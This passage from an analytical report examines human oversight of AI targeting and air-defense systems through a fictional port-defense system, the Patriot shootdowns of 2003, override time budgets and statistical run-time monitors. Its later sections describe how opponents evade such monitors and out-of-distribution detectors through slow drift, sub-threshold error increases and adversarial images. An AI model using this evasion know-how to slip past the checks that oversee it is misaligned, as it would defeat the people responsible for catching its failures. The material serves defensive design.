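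Lantern could show an analyst an unlabeled image of a building and have the analyst record what it appears to be before displaying the label "command post". The queue would have to include some buildings that Lantern did not nominate, since otherwise the analyst would know that every building shown was a nominated target. This procedure is practical for planned strikes but not for defending against a missile that will arrive in two minutes.

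Seeded test cases are examples with known answers that supervisors mix into the real work. They make targets less rare and may keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* supports the idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. In the research on rare targets, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven changes that increased detection. They also increased false alarms, which in targeting could mean more strikes on the wrong people.

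Seeded cases are still worth using in the nomination queue because they measure how often a reviewer approves wrong nominations. With six wrong nominations a day, a reviewer who approves 5 percent of them will approve about nine in a month, while one who approves everything will approve 180. A separate lock must keep seeded cases from ever reaching a unit that could fire. Seeded cases should not be used in live missile warning, where a crew might mistake a real attack for a test.

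Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and how the two decisions are combined determines which. The next table uses setting B and assumes that each reviewer independently dismisses 30 percent of true alerts and passes 5 percent of false ones.

| Review arrangement | Hostile tracks passed | Harmless tracks passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 40 |
| Two reviewers, either can pass the track | 18 | 78 |
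| Two reviewers, both must pass the track | 10 | 2 |

Either reviewer should be able to keep a warning active, but a planned strike should require approval from both. A second reviewer helps less if both make the same mistakes, and having two people search together was among the changes that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Lantern should therefore hide each reviewer's decision from the other and give them different sources where possible. Similarly, the two approvals the Israeli military requires would protect people only if the field commander examines the evidence instead of relying on the intelligence officer's signature.

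The argument for limiting the number of reviews per hour is mainly arithmetic. Setting B produces about 34 alerts an hour, which is too many for one analyst, even one working without a break. With a limit of 20 per reviewer, B needs two reviewers on duty at all times. A minimum time for each case is not enough by itself, because forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

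The limit also needs a rule for cases that exceed it. An unreviewed nomination should expire without approval, while an unreviewed warning should go to another person and stay visible to the crew as unchecked. This would slow a campaign only if commanders did not provide enough reviewers. At the reported American pace in Iran of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, a half-hour review of every target would require 10 or 11 reviewers on duty at all times.

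## Manual override: rejecting, stopping and taking over

Manual override includes rejecting a target nomination, stopping a strike that is already under way, and taking a task over from the software to do it by hand. A system can provide one of these powers without the others. For example, a targeting screen may have a "reject" button but no means of recalling a missile. A crew that is free to switch to manual control may also no longer know how to do the work.

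### What each power requires

| | Rejecting a recommendation | Stopping an action under way | Taking over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The evidence and its date, with refusal as easy as approval | One control that is always visible, and an acknowledgment from the weapon | Raw sensor data, the current mode and a list of what the software was doing |
| Communications link | Between the reviewer and the system | To the weapon or the unit that fired it, with a known delay | To sensors, weapons and neighboring units, without passing through the failed software |
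| Authority | Any reviewer, alone | Anyone who sees a reason to stop, without asking a superior | A named person on each shift |
| Time | Enough to open a separate source | Less than the weapon needs to reach its last turning point | Enough to rebuild a picture of the whole situation |
| If nobody responds | The nomination expires | The strike continues, unless the weapon needs a signal to go on | The alarm keeps running and no weapon fires |

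Rejecting a recommendation is the easiest override to provide because nothing has happened yet. Stopping is harder because the order has to reach the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and an unstable signal among the problems of using robots in harsh military conditions. An officer who presses "stop" and gets no acknowledgment can't tell whether the weapon has turned away. Designers can instead make the weapon abort unless it regularly receives a "continue" signal, but then an enemy can end the strike by jamming that signal. This risk is acceptable for a planned strike on a building, which the force can repeat, but not for an interceptor chasing an incoming missile.

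Taking over usually takes longer than rejecting or stopping. Breaking Defense cites Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot in June 2009 when its airspeed indicators froze. The autopilot disengaged without that data, leaving the pilots in full control. They could not work out what had happened, and one of them kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran an automated helicopter project at Sikorsky, told the outlet that his team's computer would return tasks to the pilot only when it had confirmed that the pilot was ready. Lantern could likewise hand over one function at a time and keep its alarm running until a named person accepts the task.

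### Overriding toward force

Suppose Lantern holds a strike because its civilian-presence check returned "unknown," and an officer wants to go ahead anyway. Overriding a hold needs different rules from stopping a strike because, as with the choice of a safe state, a mistaken strike is usually worse than a mistaken delay.

Suppose three officers are on duty, and each independently misjudges 5 percent of cases. If any one of them can stop a strike, they will wrongly stop about 143 of every 1,000 valid ones. If any one of them can also lift a hold, they will wrongly lift it for about 143 of every 1,000 protected sites. Requiring two of the three to agree before lifting a hold reduces the wrongful lifts to about 7 per 1,000, though the number will be higher if they all rely on the same picture. Lantern should let one person stop a strike, but lifting a hold should require two people, a recorded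 reason and evidence that the software did not already have. The legal limits on the strike still apply.

In self-defense, waiting for a second signature may get people killed, but there may still be time for a shorter check. On the Vincennes, a second person could have taken a few seconds to compare the false reports that the airliner was descending with the altitude on the screen, though this might not have saved the airliner.

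### The time budget

A time budget shows whether a person can use an override in time. Designers start with the seconds between the first usable sensor data and the last moment when a decision still matters. They then subtract the time the system needs to detect and display the problem, and the time the person needs to understand it and act. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Seconds available | Detection | Display | Understanding | Action | Left for checks |
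|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft | 240 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 170 |
| Cruise missile | 75 | 12 | 3 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 40 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 5 | −8 |
| Aborting an interceptor in flight | 20 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 2 | −3 |

The crew has time to challenge an unidentified aircraft by radio and call a neighboring unit. With the ballistic missile, they run out of time before they can act, so a commander has to decide beforehand whether to let the system fire by itself within narrow limits or accept that the missile may get through. The last row shows why an abort control is a poor main safeguard for a weapon with a short flight.

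Understanding takes the most time of any item in the table, and its estimate is the least certain. The table assumes that the operator is already paying attention. If an operator who has watched a quiet screen all night needs another 30 seconds, there is no time for checks in the cruise missile case either.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Most of this account of the first incident comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Before dawn on March 23, local time, a Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried the track with their identification friend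 or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

Most of the causes arose before that minute. Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

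But the crew could still have waited. The British board found that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, which would mean nobody had to approve the launch. The British inquiry is the better source because it had witness statements from both countries, and it found that the crew launched the missile, which means a human in the loop approved the shot.

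Commanders then tried to restore human control by having batteries put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready," which was meant to give people a second look. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for decades and later led the laboratory's assessment of the shootdowns.

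On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference from radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News reported that the jet crashed near Karbala and that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to Central Command's summary, in an account carried by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters then designated its flight path as a missile track. In both versions, people at two levels accepted the false identification.

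The standby arrangement failed because the "ready" command was both a reversible preparation and, in automatic mode, consent to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and the timing partly supports him, since an abort leaves very few seconds to recognize a mistake.

The next remedy overcorrected. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator has to consent explicitly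 to each engagement, so the launchers can be ready without being free to fire, as the tactical director had wanted.

### Four properties of human authority

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the presence of a person somewhere in the process does not preserve human authority. They ask for four properties in the design:

- Contestability: authorized staff can reject or override an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
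- Traceability: they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- Escalation structure: ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- Non-self-execution: the output cannot directly trigger the use of force.

Their argument is conceptual and mainly concerns dependence on commercial AI suppliers, but the Patriot cases are a useful test of the list. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could contest the classification, but their battery had only a weak link to anyone they could escalate it to. The F/A-18 was shot down because the fourth property was missing, since the software's output triggered a launch as soon as a launcher was ready. Traceability as they define it would not have been enough to prevent this, because the director needed to know the batteries' current mode. Lantern should show the mode beside every command that depends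 on it. The list also omits time and skill, both of which a crew needs to use its authority.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy system aboard the Vincennes. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. The Army and Navy used these similar functions differently.

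| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favored decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the system | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty |
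| Control over automation | Mostly all or nothing in automatic mode, according to Hawley | Crews can activate separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks |

The Navy's approach gives people more places to intervene, but the case for it is weaker than the table suggests. Under the same 1991 manual, crews were to assume a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct IFF response and time was short. A Tornado with a broken transponder would have met that condition too. On the Vincennes, several people handled the identification, but a false report spread among them, so their agreement added little evidence. The comparison also doesn't show which service makes fewer mistakes, because it gives no error rates and the two systems operate in different surroundings. It does show that the same automation can leave people with more or less control, depending on staffing, default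 modes and training.

### Training and lost skill

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users. Its main finding is that automation often increases the training operators need, because the software takes over the routine work and leaves people with whatever it cannot handle. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were or whether people could perform them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army even reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

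People who only monitor a system notice problems later and take longer to regain control. They may also lose the skills to do the task by hand. The general who requested the laboratory's assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are also the hardest to train for.

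Becoming competent on such a system takes several years of full-time work, but the Army's personnel system reassigned people sooner and often put inexperienced staff in key positions. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried a course built around deliberate practice, repeated work on difficult cases with expert instructors. The results were positive, and units bought more training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught. In 2017 Hawley was still reporting mistakes like those of 2003 in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

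This evidence comes mostly from observation, interviews and accident reports, and it does not measure how much skill a Patriot crew loses per month. But Hawley's warnings have a good record. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that his 1992 paper on the dangers of automated air defense had predicted everything that happened. For Lantern, the practical answer is to keep people doing some of the work. Analysts could build one nomination in ten by hand, and supervisors could record how long it takes and how often the analysts are wrong.

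### The dispute over override

Three recent proposals disagree about how far to rely on override, partly because they concern decisions with very different time budgets.

In his Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro argues that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm in combat. He reasons that a stressed operator often has the same information as the software and less capacity to process it. He doubts that one person under pressure would do better in a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data. Once commanders and engineers have settled which risks are acceptable, he would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

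The Tornado shootdown supports much of this. Tighter criteria, the missing IFF codes or a working data link would each have made the shot less likely, without requiring a brilliant decision in the final minute. But the Patriot crew could probably have prevented the shot by waiting, without having to outthink the software. And Stanislav Petrov rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983 by using knowledge that his computer lacked. Santoro's criticism applies to people who know no more than the system, so it is also a reason to give them a separate source of information.

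Monitoring for patterns may also need several errors before it detects a pattern. In Patriot's case, the pattern existed before the war. Hawley cites reports of close calls in 1991 and similar incidents in later tests. A monitor that counted misidentified tracks might have prevented the first death if commanders had acted on the count.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a case study of US policy, finds that Directive 3000.09 includes both control by design and direct control by an operator. Direct control is mainly for emergencies. This division makes sense for missile defense, but less so for a planned strike, where an officer may have hours to find an error that the designers missed.

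Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, with a named person accountable for each engagement. They argue that the software shapes the choice before an officer sees it, so an error can lead to a strike even when a human is formally in control. Reviews at earlier stages could catch such an error before the final approval. At the pace of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, six half-hour reviews per target would require about 63 reviewers on duty at all times, which is manageable for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users.

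The quality of the reviews is the harder problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves warn that relying on AI may erode the skills reviewers need, and six people who read the same outdated record will probably approve the same wrong target. At least one review should therefore use a separate source, and another should take place shortly before the strike, in case the situation has changed. The rule can't be applied when a ballistic missile would arrive before anyone has understood the alert.

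Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group does not claim that five seconds guarantees good judgment. It argues that training and better displays are useless without some minimum time, and that a legal minimum would force officials to justify removing people from the decision. Requiring that justification is valuable because someone must take responsibility for the exception in advance.

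The proposed five-second minimum has weak support. The group states that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven, but part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and understanding traffic is a different task from checking whether a building is a clinic. The group also cites Hawley for its claim that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but Hawley's report contains no such figure. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired. The F/A-18 case would have supported the rule better, because the launch followed automatically from an order to prepare. But the exemption would probably cover a Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

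The proposal would also not change most decision support systems, because a person already approves the strikes they support. A more useful legal minimum for these systems would specify what must be checked and require enough time to check it. Five seconds may be too short even to find and open a recent image of the site.

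## Detecting that the system is failing or that the adversary has adapted

An officer who can override a recommendation may see no reason to do so if the software shows no sign of failing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) warns that operators cannot always see that a model's performance has dropped. For example, software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Even if it failed there, its map would look as tidy as it does for Houston.

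A run-time monitor is a separate check that watches a system in use for signs of failure. When the signs are strong enough, the monitor trips, which is a signal to restrict or switch off the automation. The monitor can miss a failure, or trip when nothing is wrong, which is called a false trip. Its designers have to choose what it should watch.

### The model's own confidence

The easiest signal to monitor is the confidence score that the model already produces, but it can be badly wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence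 was 90 percent. The general who described the test gave no number of trials, so the figures are rough, but a monitor that waited for confidence to drop would have missed the failure.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains why a classifier can be confident about an object unlike anything it was trained on. A classifier learns only the features that separate the classes in its training data. One trained on cars and trucks must label a dog as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence if the dog shares a feature that separates trucks from cars. The confidence score measures how clearly one known label beats the rest, so it is weak evidence that any of them fits. The score may also be low when conditions haven't changed, as with a blurred image of an ordinary truck. It is reasonable to send low-confidence nominations to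 an analyst, but high-confidence ones still need to be checked.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead try to measure whether an input resembles the training data. Armed forces need this because they cannot train a model on every object it will encounter. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) addresses this problem with radar classifiers that reject unknown objects instead of forcing them into a known class. In Lantern, the fictional port-defense system, a rejected object would go into the "undetermined" group, which the designers already need because of the legal rule on doubt.

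One common method uses the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before it picks a label. If the numbers for a new image are far from those for the training images, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The area under the ROC curve for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. The model hadn't needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats during training, so its numbers for the two overlapped. They argue that larger models and more training data don't remove this problem, because the training still doesn't require the model to learn the missing features.

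A second difficulty is that a model may cope well with unfamiliar inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The researchers trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy noise added, and set a detector to flag about 1 percent of such images. They then ran other images through four versions of the classifier.

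| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Performance of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles without the added noise | 48–92% | Still high |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower than on the simulated images |
| Real radar images from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | No correct label available |

A monitor triggered by unfamiliar inputs would have switched off a working classifier in the first row and might have left a worse one running in the second. On the steep-angle images, the version with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection "cannot be used as a proxy measure for model performance." It did catch the photographs, which came from a completely different domain. Lantern should hold a single nomination for closer review when it is flagged,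 but require other evidence before restricting the whole function.

### Changes in the mix of outputs

Another monitor could compare the number of alerts Lantern raises with the usual number, which does not require knowing the right answers. Under setting A, the stricter of the two thresholds, Lantern raises about 118 alerts per 10,000 tracks, so a day with 300 per 10,000 would call for an explanation.

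However, the count can hide the most serious failure, the loss of real warnings. Of the 118 daily alerts, 18 are real, so a fault that halved Lantern's hit rate would lower the count to about 109. The monitor would probably miss this drop because chance alone often moves the daily count by 10 in either direction.

It can also trip when Lantern is working well, such as when more launchers appear before an offensive and Lantern correctly nominates more of them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds that existing methods for unlabeled data often raise false alarms when a shift doesn't harm the model's performance. It favors tracking how much models disagree with one another, but the guarantees for this method hold only under assumptions about how conditions have changed.

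Even a real shift can have two different causes. Suppose twice as many aircraft as usual appear without a transponder code. More aircraft may really be flying without one, or a software update may have stopped passing the code to Lantern. The first calls for a new base rate and perhaps new training data, and the second calls for a repair. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing each suspected change on older cases with known answers to estimate how well the model now performs and how much a repair would help. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. Lantern's engineers would need to keep a set of old, well-checked cases for this.

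### Disagreement between sensors

If radar detects a truck and a camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the monitor can trigger a check without determining which. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person who grows suspicious when sight and sound don't match. But they consider it an open question whether more sensors make a system harder to deceive. An opponent has to mislead several sensors at once, but each added input also gives the opponent another way to mislead the software.

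Sensors can also fail together without an adversary causing it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Two of the car's three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have produced the wrong answer. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

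Those label changes were a useful signal. Lantern's monitor could treat any object whose label keeps changing as undetermined, even if the sensors agree when an officer looks at the screen, because their agreement is weak evidence if they share a blind spot.

### The age and source of the data

Every record in Lantern carries the observation date and the source's name, and the monitor holds any nomination whose evidence is too old. This date check needs no machine learning. It addresses errors caused by outdated evidence, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported may lie behind the strike on the school in Minab.

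The check depends on how well the databases are kept. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a central US target database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A monitor that reads only the central database can detect an old record but not a newer observation stored elsewhere.

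A record's age has to be measured from the date of the observation, because correcting a spelling mistake gives a ten-year-old record a new edit date. Three entries copied from one report count as one source. The Decoder mentions automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. Public maps also contain errors, so a mismatch should pause the target nomination until that review but not decide its outcome. These checks don't catch a recent observation that is false.

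### Checking outcomes with a cumulative sum

All the signals so far are indirect. Analysts can check directly whether Lantern's error rate has risen by taking a random sample of its nominations and using separate sources to establish which were wrong. However, a real rise is hard to distinguish from chance. If the error rate is unchanged at 5 percent, 20 checked nominations contain one error on average, but about 8 percent of such batches contain three or more. A monitor that tripped at three errors in 20 would raise a false alarm for each of those batches.

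The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by accumulating evidence from one case to the next. Suppose the normal error rate is 5 percent and the designers want to know if it rises to 15 percent. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each checked case, add 1.10 if the nomination was wrong or subtract 0.11 if it was right.
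3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Trip when the total reaches 6.9.

Each amount is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the same measure of evidence that sets Lantern's alarm threshold. A wrong nomination is three times as likely at an error rate of 15 percent as at 5 percent, which gives 1.10. A right nomination is 0.89 times as likely (0.85/0.95), which gives −0.11. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the trip level of 6.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

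If the first case is wrong, the total is 1.10. Four right cases lower it to 0.66, and another wrong one raises it to 1.76. Ten right cases cancel one wrong one. At the normal error rate, 20 cases contain on average one wrong and 19 right, which lowers the total by about 1, so it keeps returning to zero. At a 15 percent error rate, they contain on average three wrong and 17 right, which raises the total by about 1.4, or 0.07 per case. The total then takes about 98 checked cases to reach 6.9.

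Without step 3, 1,000 cases at the normal error rate would lower the total to about −50. If the model then failed, the total would take more than 700 cases to return to zero.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable. A limit on false alarms determines how much evidence a test has to collect. The minimum delay is that amount divided by the average evidence each case supplies after the change, here 6.9/0.07, or roughly 100 cases. When the limit on false alarms is very strict, the cumulative-sum test comes close to this minimum, so adding checks would shorten the delay more than improving the formula would.

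The same trip level gives an average of at least about 1,000 checked cases between false trips. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the general rule that this average is at least *e* raised to the power of the trip level. The true figure can be far higher, and a rough calculation puts it near 30,000 in this example. Designers who simulated the test might therefore choose a trip level of about 3.5, which would cut the delay to about 50 cases and still give an average of about 1,000 cases between false trips.

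Raising the trip level in this test makes false trips rarer and adds fairly little delay to detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives formulas in which the time between false trips grows exponentially with the trip level, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the level by 0.7 roughly doubles the time between false trips and adds about ten cases to the delay.

### When outcomes arrive late or rarely

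The figure of 98 includes only checked cases, and Lantern keeps nominating targets while the analysts work. Suppose it nominates 100 targets a day and its error rate jumps to 15 percent.

| How analysts check | Days until the trip | Nominations by then | Wrong nominations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nomination, result the same day | 1 | 98 | 15 |
| 1 in 10, result the same day | 10 | 980 | 147 |
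| 1 in 10, result after two weeks | 24 | 2,380 | 357 |
| 1 in 50, result after two weeks | 63 | 6,300 | 945 |

Every row uses the same test, so the results differ only because of the staff and sources available for checking. At the American pace in Iran of about 340 targets a day, a model that failed on the first day would trip the test around day 20, after about 6,700 targets, if analysts checked one target in 20 with a two-week delay.

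Analysts should therefore check nominations before the strike where they can, since a recent image may show within hours whether a nomination is correct. Assessment after a strike is slower and often shows whether the building was destroyed, not whether it was a command post. Analysts must also choose the sample at random, because if they check only the sites that are easy to verify, they will measure the error rate for those sites alone.

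When few human checks are available, a second model can supplement them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the second model gives provisional answers for many cases and people establish the true answer for a few. Suppose the second model's answers imply that 8 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong. In a separate random sample of 100, they imply 9 errors, but analysts find 13. The second model's error rate is 4 percentage points too low in that sample, so adding 4 points to the original 8 percent gives a corrected estimate of 12 percent. The limit on false trips holds even if the second model is poor, but the estimate is then less precise. Methods that use no human checks need assumptions about the model's calibration that Zhang, Cai and colleagues consider difficult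 to validate.

Their method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a rise in error in a system with a long good record. After 1,000 cases at 5 percent error, Lantern would have to process another 1,000 at 15 percent before the average reached 10 percent. Its engineers could restart the average at intervals or run a cumulative-sum test alongside it.

### Ordinary drift and a deliberate opponent

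Ordinary drift can come from a change of season, a new camera or a shift in civilian traffic. It may be large, but nobody designs it to evade the monitor. An opponent who suspects that a monitor exists may try to evade it by changing behavior slowly or by staying within what the monitor accepts.

A monitor that compares each week only with the week before misses slow change. If some pattern of movement grows by 2 percent a week, no single week looks unusual, but within a year the pattern is almost three times as common. Lantern should also compare current data with a fixed baseline from a period that analysts have checked thoroughly. Harmless changes accumulate too, so someone has to update the baseline from time to time. A named person should approve each update, because automatic updates could gradually make the opponent's new behavior part of the baseline.

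The cumulative-sum test can also miss small increases in the error rate, because the average case lowers the total whenever the error rate is below about 9 percent. An opponent who pushed Lantern's error rate from 5 to 8 percent would therefore rarely trip the test, though at 100 nominations a day this would mean about 90 more wrong nominations a month. A second test tuned to a rise from 5 to 8 percent would detect it, but at the same trip level it would need about 850 checked cases, because each case provides little evidence of such a small change.

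Hiding is even harder to detect because it produces misses, and nobody reviews tracks that raise no alert. Under setting A, two of the roughly 9,900 tracks without an alert are hostile. An analyst who checked 100 of these tracks at random would have about a 2 percent chance of finding either one. Working backward from attacks is more productive. Whenever an attack arrives without a warning, analysts should trace the attacker's track through Lantern's records to find out why it raised no alert. What they learn comes too late for that attack but may prevent another miss.

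An opponent might also trip the monitor on purpose, so a force needs a fallback mode that it can afford to be pushed into.

### Detectors against opponents who know of them

Recent experiments give little reason to rely on detectors of unfamiliar inputs against a capable opponent. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 16 such detectors on four image classifiers, using images altered to make the classifier mislabel them but not to evade the detectors. The paper's own detector was the best on average, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the classifier. Two others scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, on at least one classifier. To catch 95 percent of the altered images, the paper's detector would also have flagged between 71 and 89 percent of the normal ones.

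Gursoy and Mansard also tested attacks that took their detector into account, and they report that it is not robust against them. Many of the images altered to evade it also evaded several other detectors that the attack had not targeted.

Researchers have made some progress on defenses. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that training on images altered by one kind of attack also helps against other kinds, but adds that researchers have not explored the robustness of out-of-distribution detectors enough. In the white paper *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), the German research institute fortiss says that engineering methods from cars, factories and other civilian fields also still need validation under hostile conditions. The institute wants adversarial testing in place by 2027 and validation under realistic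 operational conditions by 2030.

How far these laboratory results apply to war depends on what an opponent can change. In most experiments the attacker edits an image directly, whereas an enemy in the field usually has to alter something physical and cannot choose the camera's angle or distance. The 2022 RAND study examined this difference. With full knowledge of a simple image classifier, the researchers cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent. Without knowing its design or training data, they still cut it to 18 percent, so secrecy protected the model only a little.

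Distance protected the detector much more. The RAND team put physical markings on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Such markings had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but outdoors they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, and that older, simpler forms of concealment were often cheaper and more effective.

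One of the study's supporting arguments is weaker. It calculates that even if an attack worked on 99 percent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but the frames are nearly identical, so a deception that works on one will probably work on the next. The study also left out decoys and attacks through computer networks, and it expected methods of attack to improve. It is good evidence about the practical obstacles in 2022, but a poor basis for assuming that an opponent in 2026 faces the same ones.

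The study's lesson from the radar and radio contest of the Second World War has held up better. Each side regularly defeated the other's equipment, and the advantage went to whichever side noticed first, withdrew the compromised device and fielded a replacement. For AI, the team estimated that developing a fix takes days to weeks, distributing the software update takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. It did not estimate how long it takes to notice an attack. Unless a statistical alert catches the attack, noticing it "depends on luck and spot check frequency".

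A commander can at least control how often analysts check nominations. If a deception affects 20 nominations and analysts check 2 percent at random, they have a 33 percent chance of examining at least one of them. At 5 percent the chance is 64 percent, and at 10 percent it is 88 percent. The selection has to be unpredictable, because an opponent who could work out which cases analysts check would limit the deception to the others.

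## Switching the automation off and working without it

When a run-time monitor trips, the crew needs to know at once what stops, what replaces it and who can lift the restriction. Designers have to decide this beforehand, because a crew that improvises during an attack may switch off too much or wait too long. The following rules would suit Lantern, the fictional port-defense system.

| | Threat warning | Target nomination | Civilian-presence check |
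|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what may trip it | The monitor or the crew leader | The monitor, or any analyst alone | The monitor, or any reviewer alone |
| What goes off | AI classification for the affected sensor or sector | Nominations from the affected region, data source or model version | The check for the affected area, which then returns "unknown" |
| What takes over | A fixed-rule alarm with its own sensor, and staff who screen tracks | Analysts who build the list by hand | People who watch the video, while strikes hold |
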